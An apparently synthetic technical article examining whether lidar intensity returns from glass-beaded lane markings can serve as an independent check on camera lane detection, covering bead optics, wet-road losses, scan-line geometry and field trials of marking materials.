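# Lidar intensity returns as independent evidence of painted lane markings

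## Painted lanes, lidar brightness and the case for a second sensor

Lane markings are the lines of paint, plastic or tape that divide a road into lanes. Cars that steer themselves within a lane usually find those lines with a camera. Some cars also carry a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses and also records how strong each return is. Most road markings contain small glass beads that make them visible under headlights at night. The beads return laser light too, so a marking often appears in lidar data as a bright stripe on a darker road.

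A vehicle with both a camera and lidar therefore has two ways to find the same line, and its software can compare them. The comparison could help when the camera fails by accident, for example in low sun, and perhaps also when somebody has altered the road to mislead the camera. The comparison's reliability depends a good deal on details such as what road crews put in the paint and what the intensity values in a lidar file represent.

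### What a marking consists of

According to the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), every marking material contains a binder that acts as glue, pigment for colour, and glass beads on the surface that act as reflectors. Materials are mostly named after their binder. Most of the recent markings on the state's roads are thermoplastic (a plastic that crews apply hot), water-based paint or preformed tape.

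Crews can mix the beads into the material beforehand or drop them onto the wet surface, where they sink until the material sets. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Scale Quality Evaluation of Road Markings from Glass Bead Distribution* that beads should ideally be 50–60% embedded. Their test samples had a coat 0.6 mm thick and beads between 0.3 and 1.25 mm across, so some beads were wider than the coat was deep. Thermoplastic has beads all the way through, and TxDOT notes that traffic often exposes the deeper ones as it wears the binder down.

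A bead that sits too high or too low in a marking scatters light instead of returning it. Brinster, Hodaei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mobile LiDAR Intensity Data for Inventorying Durable Tape Pavement Markings*, explain that air temperature, material temperature and bead size all affect how deep the beads settle, so thermoplastic and epoxy markings vary from one job to the next. Makers of preformed tape can control the depth in the factory. Indiana's requirements for new markings reflect this difference, with a minimum R_L of 300 millicandelas per square metre per lux for thermoplastic and epoxy, and 650 for tape. R_L is the standard measure of a marking's night-time retroreflection under headlights.

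Retroreflection sends light back towards its source. Diffuse reflection, as from plain paint, paper and asphalt, scatters light in many directions. A glass bead retroreflects by bending incoming light and returning it roughly parallel to its original path. Drivers benefit because their eyes are near their headlights. A lidar's source and detector are even closer together. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* (2018) describes the gap between them as negligible, which is why retroreflecting surfaces stand out sharply from diffuse ones in the sensor's data.

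### How a camera keeps a car between the lines

The function is usually called automated lane centring, and *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical system works. Software crops each camera frame to the part that shows the road. A neural network picks out points on the lane lines, and a further step fits curves through them. A control program then computes a path, typically midway between the left and right curves, and the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the car turns its wheels, within a limit on how fast the steering may change.

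On the production system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering could change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even a wildly wrong result from one frame could therefore turn the steering by no more than 1.25° before the next frame arrived, which at 45 mph would move the car about 0.3 mm sideways. That is harmless, but a run of bad frames can do harm, because the control program has no information about the road other than the curves and will follow them quite accurately even when they bend the wrong way.

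Cameras also depend on ambient light. *Longitudinal Degradation of Pavement Marking Detectability for Mobile LiDAR Sensing Technology* describes vision systems as sensitive to shadows and lighting noise, and lidar as robust to both. Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, tested the claim about lidar. They drove on a test track towards a setting sun, which made the lanes hard to see in the camera images, and on motorways in daylight and on a cloudy evening. Their lidar method performed about equally well in all three conditions.

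### What a lidar records

A laser diode emits a very short pulse, which strikes a surface, and a detector picks up the part that returns. The distance to the surface is $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the round-trip time. A pulse takes about 200 billionths of a second to return from a patch of road 30 m away.

Hesai's *Pandar128E3X 128-Channel Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2023) describes a fairly typical large sensor. It has 128 laser channels on a rotating motor, uses near-infrared light at 905 nanometres and produces up to 3,456,000 points per second when it reports one return per pulse. Each laser traces a row of points across the road, called a scan line. Software uses the distance and beam direction to place each point in three dimensions, and the full set of points is called the point cloud. The motor turns ten or twenty times a second, so the sensor completes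 several sweeps in the time it takes a steering error to build up.

A flat painted marking is too thin for this lidar to detect by its height. Hesai gives an average range accuracy of ±2 cm at ordinary distances, and the test coats of Lu and colleagues were 0.6 mm thick. The sensor can therefore distinguish the marking from the asphalt only by its brightness.

Lidars report brightness in more than one form. Ouster's *Lidar Data*, which documents another maker's sensors, lists the following for each point in the default format:

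- range, in millimetres;
- signal, a measure of the laser light that came back, in photons;
- reflectivity, a corrected figure that fits in one byte (a whole number from 0 to 255);
- ambient near-infrared light, which mostly means sunlight in the daytime.

Only the signal and reflectivity channels measure the strength of the sensor's own pulse. The ambient channel is effectively a passive infrared photograph, so it depends on outside light. The newest Ouster sensors can also add red, green and blue values to every point. These may be useful for other purposes, but a check that relied on them would again depend on the road's visible appearance, which is what it was supposed to check.

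### Intensity and reflectivity

Intensity is the strength a lidar reports for a returned pulse. It depends on the surface, the distance to it and the angle at which the beam hits it. The same line gives a weaker return at 40 m than at 10 m. Lidar makers use "reflectivity" to mean intensity that they have corrected for distance, and sometimes for other effects, so that the figure describes the surface itself.

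The correction improved line detection in a test by Certad and colleagues, who mounted a 64-channel Ouster lidar on a Toyota. They drew 200 random frames from their test-track recordings and 200 from the motorways, then ran the same line-finding program on each frame with raw intensity and with reflectivity. They measured performance by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real marking points that the program found). Reflectivity scored 95.51% and intensity 91.74%. Most of the gain was in precision, which rose from 91.67% to 97.04%, while recall rose by only about two points. Raw intensity mainly led the program to accept more lines that were not there, which is a particular problem for a sensor whose job would be to expose false lines.

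Correction does not remove every unwanted effect on intensity. Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity* describes a correction for range and sensor sensitivity but does not mention the beam's angle, which gets shallower the farther away the beam hits the road. Certad and colleagues had to compute a separate brightness threshold for each laser, because two lasers can give different readings for the same surface.

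### A reading of 100 is not a measurement of anything in particular

Many lidars report reflectivity as a number from 0 to 255. Each manufacturer chooses its own scale, so the same number can mean different physical reflectivities on different sensors. Hesai offers three scales on one sensor, selectable in a settings menu. In the table, 100% means the return from a perfectly diffuse white surface.

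| Sensor and setting | Reading of 50 | Reading of 100 | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai Pandar128E3X, linear (default) | 50% | 100% | 255% |
| Hesai Pandar128E3X, nonlinear mapping 1 | 4.08% | 15.87% | 242% (at 254) |
| Hesai Pandar128E3X, nonlinear mapping 2 | 24.23% | 80.14% | 255.08% |
| Velodyne VLP-32C | 50% | 100% | an "ideal" retroreflection |
| Ouster calibrated reflectivity | 50% | 100% | 864 times a 100% diffuse surface |

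Velodyne and Ouster both reserve values of 0–100 for diffuse surfaces and 101–255 for retroreflectors. On Ouster sensors the upper range is logarithmic, so a step from 150 to 160 represents a very different change in reflectivity from a step from 50 to 60. Reflectivity percentages can exceed 100 because makers calibrate against diffuse targets, and a surface that concentrates its reflection back towards the sensor can easily return more light than a white diffuse one.

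Hesai recommends mapping 2 for surfaces of low reflectivity, "especially lane markings". Between roughly 13% and 19% reflectivity, that mapping has twenty steps compared with about six on the linear scale, so a faint line is more likely to stand out from the asphalt. Velodyne, by contrast, groups lane markings with street signs and licence plates as retroreflectors that its sensor detects easily.

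Road data suggest that both makers are partly right. Brinster and colleagues drove a van with Velodyne lidars along 73 miles of Interstate 74 in Indiana. When they averaged intensity over half-mile stretches, a cut-off of 80 on the 0–255 scale separated preformed tape from ordinary painted lines. A new piece of white tape that they measured elsewhere read 135. If their sensors used the same scale as the VLP-32C, good tape can reach the retroreflector range, while ordinary paint on a working road reads well below it, even with beads.

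That cut-off of 80 does not carry over to other equipment. On the Hesai sensor, a reading of 80 would mean 80%, 10.17% or 57.56% reflectivity, depending on the menu setting. Contrast within a single scan does carry over, and Hesai's *Reflectivity* describes lane-line mapping in terms of how much the line differs from the surrounding asphalt.

### The proposal

A camera records visible light from the sun, the sky or a lamp after it reflects off the road, while a lidar measures the return from its own infrared pulse. Someone who wants to mislead a lane-finding camera works on visible appearance, as Sato and colleagues did when they designed grey, dirt-like patterns to print on adhesive road patches. Such a mark doesn't need to return infrared laser light in the shape of a line, so it may well be a camera-only mark, meaning a marking, patch or shadow that changes the camera's lane estimate but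 gives lidar no matching line. If so, the disagreement between the two sensors is a warning that the camera's estimate may be wrong.

There is decent evidence that cameras and lidar respond to different properties of a surface. Brinster and colleagues found tape and paint very difficult to tell apart in photographs, even close up, but the lidar readings separated them clearly. However, a dim return can come from a genuine line that has been painted over as well as from a false one. On a cycle path in the same study, where somebody had painted over parts of the old tape, the lidar reading for the genuine white line fell from 100 on bare tape to 54 under the paint, and the reading for the genuine yellow line fell from 111 to 30.

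A mark without beads can also be bright. Hesai lists newspaper at 55% reflectivity and white cardboard at 90%, against 15% for black plastic. These materials are diffuse and have no retroreflection, so a white sheet on dark asphalt might stand out in lidar for the same reason it stands out to the eye. According to the proposal, a mark that fools a camera need not look like a line to a lidar, but it still could.

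The value of a second sensor also depends on conditional independence, which means that, given the true state of the road, an error by one sensor gives no information about whether the other is wrong too. If the sensors' errors have a common cause, both can give the same wrong answer. Worn paint may be such a cause, because it can make both the camera and the lidar miss a line.

Three questions follow, and it is easy to run them together.

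- **Does lidar register genuine lines?** If it often misses them, it will contradict a camera that is right, and the warnings will be worthless. Certad and colleagues tried to test their method in rain and had to give up, because their sensor could not detect the road at all under a layer of water.
- **Does lidar register an attacker's mark?** A patch that comes out as a bright stripe would confirm the camera's error. A patch that leaves no stripe would expose it, provided that lidar does register the real lines nearby.
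- **Can an attacker satisfy both sensors?** This would be forged agreement, a false line made so that camera and lidar both report it. Road suppliers sell retroreflective tape, and it does its job wherever somebody sticks it down.

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Testing lidar on a patch printed without any thought of lidar shows only how well it works against an attacker who ignored it. Sato and colleagues assume a more capable attacker, who has obtained the same lane-centring system as the victim and knows fully how it works. If the car cross-checked its camera against lidar, an attacker with that much knowledge would know about the cross-check too.

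## What optics predicts: paint, beads, water and beam spacing

Lidar can detect a real painted line only if a pulse lands on the paint and enough of its light returns to the sensor. Simple optics and geometry give rough estimates of the chance of a hit and the amount of light returned, both of which fall quickly with distance.

### How a diffuse road fades

Suppose a pulse of power $P_t$ lands entirely on a diffuse surface such as bare asphalt. The surface reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the light, called its reflectance, and scatters it over the whole hemisphere above the road. The sensor's receiving lens, of diameter $D$, catches a share of that light which shrinks with the square of the distance $R$. The angle matters too. By Lambert's cosine law, which *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) applies to car lidars, a diffuse surface sends less light sideways than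 straight up, in proportion to the cosine of the angle $\theta$ from the perpendicular. The received power is therefore

$$P_r = P_t\,\rho\,\frac{D^2}{4R^2}\,\cos\theta\;\eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for losses in the sensor and the air. Schwab and Kolbe (2026), in *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning*, start from the radar range equation, which has $R^4$ in the denominator. The two forms agree for a road, because the area that the beam lights up grows as $R^2$ and cancels half of the loss.

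For a sensor at height $h$ above a flat road, $\cos\theta = h/R$. The return from a diffuse road is then proportional to $\rho h/R^3$. Between 10 m and 40 m it falls 64-fold, with a factor of 16 due to distance and a factor of 4 due to the angle. At 40 m, a beam from a roof-mounted sensor 1.8 m up meets the road at only 2.6° to the surface. If a reflectivity channel corrects only for distance, the factor of 4 remains, and the same asphalt appears a quarter as reflective at 40 m as at 10 m.

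Real sensors and roads depart from this law. In *Off-Road LiDAR Intensity Based Semantic Segmentation* (2024), the inverse-square rule held only beyond about 6 m. Asphalt is also rough, and some faces of its stones point towards the car, so intensity probably falls less at shallow angles than the cosine predicts. Dim returns are also noisier, and some software discards them. For example, the mapping program in *Intensity-SLAM* (2021) ignores points of low intensity.

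Paint without beads follows the same law as the asphalt around it. If the paint reflects 60% of the light and the road 15%, the line is four times as bright as the road at every distance, though both returns weaken towards the noise level as distance increases.

An ideal retroreflector sends light back in a narrow cone whatever the angle, so the return doesn't depend on the cosine and falls only as $1/R^2$. Between 10 m and 40 m the return drops 16-fold, and the line's contrast with the asphalt should grow fourfold. Road beads fall short of this ideal by an amount that depends largely on their glass.

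### A ray through a bead

The refractive index of a material, $n$, describes how strongly it bends light. When parallel rays strike a glass sphere of radius $r$, the front surface bends them towards a focus at a distance

$$f = \frac{n\,r}{n-1}$$

behind that surface. The back wall of the bead is at $2r$. With $n = 2$ the focus falls exactly there, and light that reflects at that point leaves parallel to the way it came in. With $n = 1.9$ the focus is at $2.1r$, which is nearly as good. Ordinary glass, with $n = 1.5$, focuses at $3r$, a full radius beyond the back wall.

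According to TxDOT's *Refractive Index*, most beads in American road striping have a refractive index of 1.50 and come from recycled windowpanes. Beads with indices of 1.65 and 1.90 need virgin glass, cost more and may be slightly less durable.

*Assessing the Refractive Index of Glass Beads for Use in Road-marking Applications* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2019) traces a ray that enters a bead, reflects once at the back and leaves through the front. If the ray strikes the bead at an angle $a$ from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle $b$, where $\sin a = n \sin b$, it leaves at an angle of $4b - 2a$ from the direction straight back to its source. For a ray that strikes at 10°, this angle is 6.6° when $n = 1.5$ and 1.0° when $n = 1.9$. The cheaper bead, with $n = 1.5$, therefore returns a lidar's light in a broader, weaker cone than the more expensive bead, with $n = 1.9$.

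Shin and colleagues traced such rays at steps of 0.01° and weighted each one with the Fresnel equations, which give the shares of light that reflect and pass through at a boundary between two transparent materials. Their calculated return, for a detector 0.2° from the source, peaked at an index between 1.9 and 2.0. They then measured eleven batches of commercial beads, with indices from about 1.5 to 2.4, and most of the batches of known index lay close to the calculated curve. The clearest exception was a batch of bubbly, badly shaped beads, which returned more light than the model predicted for reasons the researchers could not explain.

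These beads had no paint behind them, so light reflected off bare glass at the back, which reflects only about 4% of it when $n = 1.5$. On a road, the back of the bead sits in pigmented binder, which reflects far more light but scatters it. Some of the scattered light passes back through the bead towards the source, so ordinary beads in paint should return more light than the bare-bead model implies.

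The binder also explains why beads should be embedded slightly more than halfway, as Lu and colleagues advise. Light from a headlight 30 m away arrives only about 1.2° above the horizontal, so it crosses the bead almost level and meets the far wall just below the middle. A bead that sits too high has no pigment behind that spot, while one that sits too low has binder covering the front, where the light has to enter.

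### The same bead under water

The closer a bead's refractive index is to that of its surroundings, the less the bead bends light. Water has an index of about 1.33, so the formula for a submerged bead uses $n/1.33$ instead of $n$. The table gives the focus for the grades of bead on the market, with the back wall always at $2r$. It also gives the width of the light patch on the back wall, as a fraction of the width of the incoming light, for rays near the centre of the bead.

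| Refractive index | Focus, dry | Focus, under water | Patch width, dry | Patch width, under water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 3.0r | 8.8r | 33% | 77% |
| 1.65 | 2.5r | 5.2r | 21% | 61% |
| 1.90 | 2.1r | 3.3r | 5% | 40% |
| 2.40 | 1.7r | 2.2r | 17% | 11% |

Under water, an ordinary bead hardly focuses light, and the line loses most of its brightness advantage over plain paint. A bead with a refractive index of 2.40 works about as well wet as one with an index between 1.65 and 1.90 does dry. The ideal index under water would be 2.66, twice water's index of 1.33.

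In a companion paper, *Correlations between Refractive Index and Retroreflectance of Glass Beads*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested their beads in water and confirmed the pattern. The calculated return rose steadily up to a refractive index of about 2.6, and most of the measurements followed it. The team knew of no commercial bead with an index above roughly 2.4, and clear glass is hard to make above 1.8. They also mixed 1.9 beads with 2.4 beads, which are meant for wet weather. Every increase in the share of wet-weather beads raised the return under water and lowered it in air. A road authority therefore has to choose how much dry performance to give up, and the wet-weather beads cost a lot more.

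Their wet readings were erratic until they cleaned the beads with ultrasound in acetone and ethanol and soaked them for a day, because oil and tiny pores kept water off the glass. Beads on a road don't get this treatment, so a real marking in the rain may differ quite a bit from the calculated curve, particularly with low-index beads.

Full immersion is also the worst case. TxDOT's *Bead Size* notes that large beads can rise above a thin film of water that covers small ones. If the beads that Lu and colleagues tested were half sunk in binder, the smallest would rise 0.15 mm above it and the largest about 0.6 mm. A film 0.3 mm deep would therefore cover the smallest beads and leave the largest partly dry.

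### Water as a mirror and as a filter

A smooth film of water reflects some of the light like a mirror before the light reaches the bead, and it reflects more at shallower angles. Swarco's *Field Guide Glass Beads*, a manufacturer's publication, says that for drivers this means the light continues away from the car instead of coming back.

The Fresnel equations give the size of the loss. For unpolarised light from a sensor 1.8 m up, a smooth film reflects about 33% at 10 m, 57% at 20 m and 75% at 40 m. Light that enters the water loses the same fraction when it crosses the surface again on the way out, so the round trip leaves at most 44% of the dry return at 10 m and 6% at 40 m. With the 64-fold fall for a diffuse road included, wet asphalt returns less than 1/400 as much light at 40 m as at 10 m. Rain roughens the surface, so a real film is a poorer mirror than this, but it isn't surprising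 that Certad and colleagues lost the road altogether.

Water also absorbs light, by an amount that depends strongly on the laser's wavelength. Kou, Labrie and Chylek (1993), in *Refractive indices of water and ice*, measured a quantity $k$, from which the absorption per unit length is $4\pi k/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Their value at 1548 nm, $1.50 \times 10^{-4}$, gives about 12 per centimetre. For shorter wavelengths, *Optical phantoms for the characterization and validation of imaging and spectroscopy* describes a window of low absorption from about 600 to 900 nm, followed by a peak of 0.45 per centimetre at 980 nm. A wavelength of 905 nm is just outside the window and well below 980 nm, so 0.45 per centimetre is a safe upper limit for a 905 nm laser.

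A beam arriving at a shallow angle bends downwards as it enters a water film half a millimetre deep, and travels about 1.5 mm through the water on its way in and out. Roughly 16% of the light remains after that path at 1550 nm, and at least 93% remains at 905 nm.

A 1550 nm sensor can make up for some of this with a stronger pulse, because the eye tolerates that wavelength better. Kutila, Pyykönen and colleagues (2018), in *Automotive LiDAR performance verification in fog and rain*, put the permitted power advantage at 20 times. With that advantage, 1550 nm gives a stronger return than 905 nm only through water films up to about 0.9 mm deep. Their own 1550 nm prototype emitted about a thousand times the pulse energy of the 905 nm lidar beside it, which would move the break-even depth to about 2 mm. After they corrected for the difference in power, fog in a test chamber weakened the two wavelengths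 about equally. Fog scatters light more than it absorbs it, so this result is weak evidence about standing water.

### R_L and what a lidar measures

Road authorities already measure how well their markings retroreflect, but those measurements predict lidar brightness only roughly.

R_L is the luminance of the marking (its brightness as seen from a given direction) divided by the illuminance that reaches it, measured on a plane perpendicular to the incoming light. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measurement of Retroreflective Pavement Marking Materials* (2018) sets the geometry to represent a driver looking at a line 30 m ahead, with a headlight 0.65 m above the road and eyes at 1.2 m. The light arrives 1.24° above the surface, and the directions from the marking to the lamp and eye differ by 1.05°. ASTM now lists this edition as historical.

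The definition allows a rough conversion to lidar readings. The white surface that sets a lidar's 100% mark presumably faces the sensor squarely. Such a surface sends back $1/\pi$ of the light per unit of solid angle. A marking sends back $R_L$, in candelas rather than millicandelas, so the lidar should read $\pi R_L$. Indiana's minimum of 300 for new thermoplastic gives 94%, and its minimum of 650 for tape gives 204%. These figures fit the readings of Brinster and colleagues rather well, since their new tape was above 100 and ordinary painted lines mostly averaged below 80.

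By the same arithmetic, white paint without beads would return little light to its source at shallow angles. In the standard geometry, a perfect white matte surface has an R_L of only about 7, less than a fortieth of Indiana's minimum for thermoplastic. For a lidar 1.8 m up and 30 m away, a white matte sheet flat on the road would read about 6% without a correction for angle. It would still be brighter than the asphalt, but much dimmer than a good beaded line.

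The conversion wrongly assumes that a lidar and a driver see the marking in the same way. At 30 m, the lidar's beam meets the road at 3.4°, nearly three times as steeply as the headlight's. If the lidar's emitter and receiver are 2 cm apart, the angle between them at that distance is only about 0.04°, so the sensor sits at the centre of the returned cone, while the driver's eyes are a degree off centre. This should matter little with ordinary beads, because their cone is several degrees wide, but it could matter a lot with high-index beads. Shin and colleagues calculated that as the detector moves closer to the source, the best index rises and the peak narrows. Two markings with equal R_L may therefore return different lidar intensities if their beads differ. TxDOT says there is no simple conversion even between visible-light readings taken with 15 m and 30 m geometries.

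The remaining difference between R_L meters and lidar is wavelength. ASTM requires an R_L meter to weight light as the human eye does. As an optional check, the standard suggests adding a filter that passes only light beyond about 715 nm, which should in theory reduce the reading to zero. R_L therefore excludes, by design, all the light that a 905 or 1550 nm laser uses. This difference may affect how colours compare. Yellow pigment absorbs blue light and lowers a line's visible brightness, but on the Indiana cycle path bare yellow tape gave a slightly higher lidar reading than white.

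A useful statistical relationship is still possible. A project for the State of Oregon concluded that survey vehicles with lidar can produce accurate estimates of the retroreflectivity of pavement markings. The project could not produce accurate estimates for road signs, because they return so much light that they saturate the sensor.

### Where the scan lines fall

A marking can be in perfect condition and still go unrecorded because no beam hits it. Take a sensor 1.8 m above a flat road, with 64 beams spread evenly over 45°. Neighbouring beams are 0.71° apart, or 0.0125 radians. On the road, at a distance $x$ ahead, that angle becomes a gap of

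$$\Delta x \approx 0.0125 \times \frac{x^2 + h^2}{h}$$

| Distance ahead | Gap between scan lines | Length of road under one beam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.7 m | 0.2 m |
| 20 m | 2.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 40 m | 11 m | 3.2 m |

The last column assumes a beam that spreads by 1.5 milliradians sideways and 3.6 vertically, which is a typical order of magnitude. At 40 m the beam is 6 cm wide and 14 cm tall, but it hits the road at such a shallow angle that its spot is about 3 m long. The spots and the gaps between them grow at the same rate, so a single sweep lights about 29% of a line's length at any distance.

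This spacing between scan lines is tolerable for a solid line, since every scan line that reaches it crosses it somewhere. It is a bigger problem for broken lines, which on American roads usually have dashes about 3 m long and gaps of about 9 m. At a range of 20 m, a scan line nearly always lands on a given dash. At 40 m, the centre of a scan line lands on the dash only about a quarter of the time, and the laser spot touches any part of it a little over half the time. The height of the sensor matters as much as the number of beams. The same unit mounted in a bumper 0.6 m above the road would leave 33 m between scan lines at 40 m.

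A long spot also stretches the returning pulse. The far end of a 3 m spot is about 3 m farther from the sensor than the near end, so a pulse of a few nanoseconds comes back spread over about 20 nanoseconds. *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* (2018) modelled this effect and found that the returning pulse flattens and skews as the angle gets shallower. If a sensor reports the height of the pulse instead of its total energy, intensity will fall faster than $h/R^3$. If the spot covers part of a dash and part of the bare road, the reading is a mixture of the two, but a beaded line can be so much brighter than asphalt that even a partial hit may stand out.

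Software then has to detect the line from these few points. With 2,048 readings per turn, neighbouring points are about 12 cm apart at 40 m, so a painted line 10 to 15 cm wide gets about one point per scan line. On the example sensor, a 3 m dash gets perhaps sixteen points at 10 m and two to four at 20 m. Certad and colleagues' program discarded any candidate line with ten points or fewer.

That threshold probably made them miss some genuine lines. With reflectivity data, their recall was about 95% on the test track and on a motorway near Bonn, but 89% on another motorway near Linz. They attribute the lower figure to worn markings and speed, saying that the points on the dashed centre line became too sparse at 100 km/h. Speed alone is an odd explanation, because the method works on single sweeps. All the beams pass a given direction at almost the same moment, so the car's speed hardly changes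 the spacing within one sweep. Longer gaps between dashes on motorways would also make the points sparser, and seem a more likely cause.

### Ways to close the gaps

Doubling the number of beams to 128 over the same 45° halves the spacing to 5.5 m at 40 m, which is still longer than a dash. Uneven spacing is more efficient, because most beams in an even fan point at the sky or at the road close to the car, where coverage is already dense. The stretch of road from 20 m to 60 m occupies only 3.4° of the sensor's view. About 28 beams, 0.125° apart, cover it with scan lines 1.9 m apart at 40 m. The 3.2 m spots then overlap, so the beams illuminate every part of a lane line at that distance.

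Software can also combine successive sweeps. At 100 km/h and ten sweeps a second, the car and its pattern of scan lines move 2.8 m between sweeps. Four sweeps therefore fill an 11 m gap between scan lines with lines 2.8 m apart, enough to put at least one on nearly every 3 m dash. Certad and colleagues review earlier methods, including one that stacks consecutive scans into a reflectivity image and another that uses the vehicle's record of its own motion to keep track of successive scans.

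Stacking sweeps requires an accurate estimate of the car's motion, because errors blur or displace the line. It also takes time: four sweeps last 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 11 m. Waiting for the dash to come closer is simpler. At 20 m even the evenly spaced sensor would normally hit it, but at the same speed the car is then only 0.7 seconds away. In stationary traffic, stacking adds no coverage because every sweep falls on the same strips of road.

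## Controlled trials of marking materials in dry, wet and foggy conditions

Researchers have tested these optical predictions by pointing lidars at markings of known quality on closed tracks, in a climatic wind tunnel and on a German motorway. Most of the trials compare flat markings, which are smooth coats that follow the road surface, with structured markings, which are raised lumps of plastic a few millimetres high with gaps between them that let water drain.

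### Better beads on a dry road

In *Effect of road marking materials on LiDAR response*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of better beads at the St. Valentin proving ground in Austria. Their lane had three stripes on each side, each 6 m long and 12 cm wide. The stripes on the right were flat, with ordinary beads of refractive index 1.5, and had an average R_L of 201. Those on the left were structured, with "premium" beads of index 1.6–1.7, and averaged 749. A car with a 128-beam lidar 1.8 m above the ground followed another car through the lane 25 times at 30–60 km/h. The preprint gives the laser's wavelength as 950 nm, which is unusual for a car lidar and may be an error for 905 nm.

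The median intensity was 0.24 for the ordinary line and 0.37 for the premium one, as fractions of the top of the sensor's 0–255 scale. The gap widened with distance:

| Distance ahead | Ordinary flat line | Premium structured line |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 m | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 15–30 m | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 30–45 m | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Loss from nearest to farthest | 36% | 13% |

Plain paint should do much worse because it reflects diffusely. If the sensor corrects for distance but not for angle, the paint should lose about four fifths of its reading between the middle of the nearest band and the middle of the farthest. Even the ordinary beads therefore kept a good deal of their retroreflection at shallow angles.

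The ordinary line's true loss was probably larger than 36%, because the software discarded points below a fixed intensity. In the farthest band, a quarter of the ordinary line's remaining points had intensities between 0.15 and 0.16, which suggests that the cut-off was removing dimmer ones. The ordinary line also gave fewer points at that distance, with a median of six against nine.

R_L was nearly four times as high on the premium line as on the ordinary line, but intensity was only about 50% higher. On a scale where 100 stands for a perfect diffuse white surface, the rough conversion from R_L predicts readings of 63 for the ordinary line and 235 for the premium line. The measured medians correspond to 61 and 94. The ordinary line fits the prediction well, if this sensor uses such a scale. The premium line's reading may be lower than predicted because some pulses landed in the gaps between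 the lumps, or because the sensor compresses its scale above 100, as Ouster's does.

Swarco's *LiDAR*, the bead maker's account of the trial, reports that premium beads doubled the return intensity, though this is true only beyond 30 m. It also says the lines had been on the track for over a year.

The trial changed the beads, the texture and the side of the road at once, so it can't show how much the beads contributed. Deng, Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the beads' effect in *LiDAR-based lane marking encoding using reflectivity variation*. In a university laboratory, they varied the distribution of beads on the surface of thermoplastic lines to write a binary code that a lidar could read, so beads alone can evidently change the reading enough for a lidar to distinguish.

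### Tape and ordinary lines in Dresden

A comparison of tape with conventional lines would be more useful for the cross-check, since ordinary roads have a lot of dull paint. *Empirical Evaluation of a Novel Lane Marking Type for Camera and LiDAR* (Eckelmann, Trautmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a test field of about 50 by 70 m with both materials. The outer line was 3M retroreflective tape with an R_L of 352, and the centre and inner lines were conventional, with an R_L of 50.

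The researchers drove a lap with a 64-channel lidar and a small greyscale camera, and compared the detected lines with surveyed positions. A frame counted as a failure if the program found no line or placed it more than 1.5 m off, a generous tolerance for keeping a car in its lane.

| | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on tape | 7.9% | 22.68% |
| Failure rate on conventional lines | no result | 22.26% |
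| Average position error on tape | 0.76 m | 0.88 m |
| Greatest length of line detected | 31 m | 16 m |

The lidar program covered only the tape, so the trial lacks the figure required for the cross-check and provides no evidence on whether the sensor could have found lines with an R_L of 50.

The camera's higher failure rate also has little to do with the marking material, since it failed about equally often on both. It failed mainly because lines left its field of view in tight bends and a crash barrier near the outer line interfered with detection. Its failure rate dropped to 1% when finding any one of the lines was enough. The lidar's failures are more relevant here because they occurred where other retroreflective objects near the track gave strong returns, which the program wrongly identified as part of the line.

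### R_L as a predictor by day and night

Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, tested a wider range of markings, including badly worn ones. They chose nine 100 m segments of the right-hand lane of a German motorway. The white markings were either flat (tape and sprayed plastic) or structured, with lumps 2.5–4 mm high. The broken lines were 15 cm wide and the solid ones 30 cm. A car with a camera behind the windscreen and a 32-channel, 905 nm lidar on the roof covered every segment four times, in conditions labelled day/dry, day/moist, night/dry and night/wet.

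For both sensors they computed the marking's contrast with the road,

$$C = \frac{I_m - I_p}{I_p}$$

where $I_m$ is the average brightness of the marking and $I_p$ that of the pavement. A contrast of 1 means that the marking is twice as bright as the road.

On a dry road at night, a straight line fitted to R_L accounted for 96% of the variation in lidar contrast among flat markings, and an extra 100 units of R_L added about 1.4 to the contrast. For structured markings, a separate line accounted for 55%, and the same increase added only 0.8. The daytime results were almost identical, as expected for a sensor with its own light source. There were only six flat and eight structured markings, so the percentages could easily change with a larger sample.

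The paper reports that R_L works equally well on moist roads, but the test was weak. Both daytime surveys took place in overcast weather, at 82% and 88% humidity. For two of the six flat markings, every camera and lidar value is identical in both conditions, so some of the moist data may repeat the dry data.

Two worn, flat, broken lines show a possible problem for the cross-check. A camera could quite plausibly detect them in daylight while a lidar found almost nothing, even on a dry road with no attempt to deceive either sensor. The lines had R_L values of 38 and 40. Their daytime camera contrast was 0.54 and 0.60, not far below the average of 0.67 for flat markings, but their lidar contrast was 0.18 and 0.14, against 6.69 for the best flat line.

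No comparable measure predicted the camera's daytime performance. Road authorities describe a marking's daytime brightness by Qd, measured under diffuse light like that from an overcast sky. Biermeier and colleagues compared the Qd of each marking with that of the surrounding pavement. For structured markings, this Qd contrast had no clear relationship with camera contrast. For flat markings, higher Qd contrast was strongly associated with lower camera contrast, the opposite of what would be expected.

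They suggest that the camera's pixels were already at their maximum brightness, so whiter paint could not appear any brighter. Line width may also have contributed. The three flat markings with the highest Qd contrast were all narrow broken lines on the left, and the three with the lowest were all wide solid lines on the right. The effect of Qd therefore cannot be separated from the effects of width and position using these six lines.

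### Rain, fog and standing water

*Visibility of various road markings for machine vision* (Burghardt, Popp and colleagues, 2021) tested eight materials in rain, fog and simulated headlight glare in a climatic wind tunnel in Vienna. On average, moisture reduced camera contrast by 80% (range 69–86%) and lidar intensity by 84% (range 72–96%).

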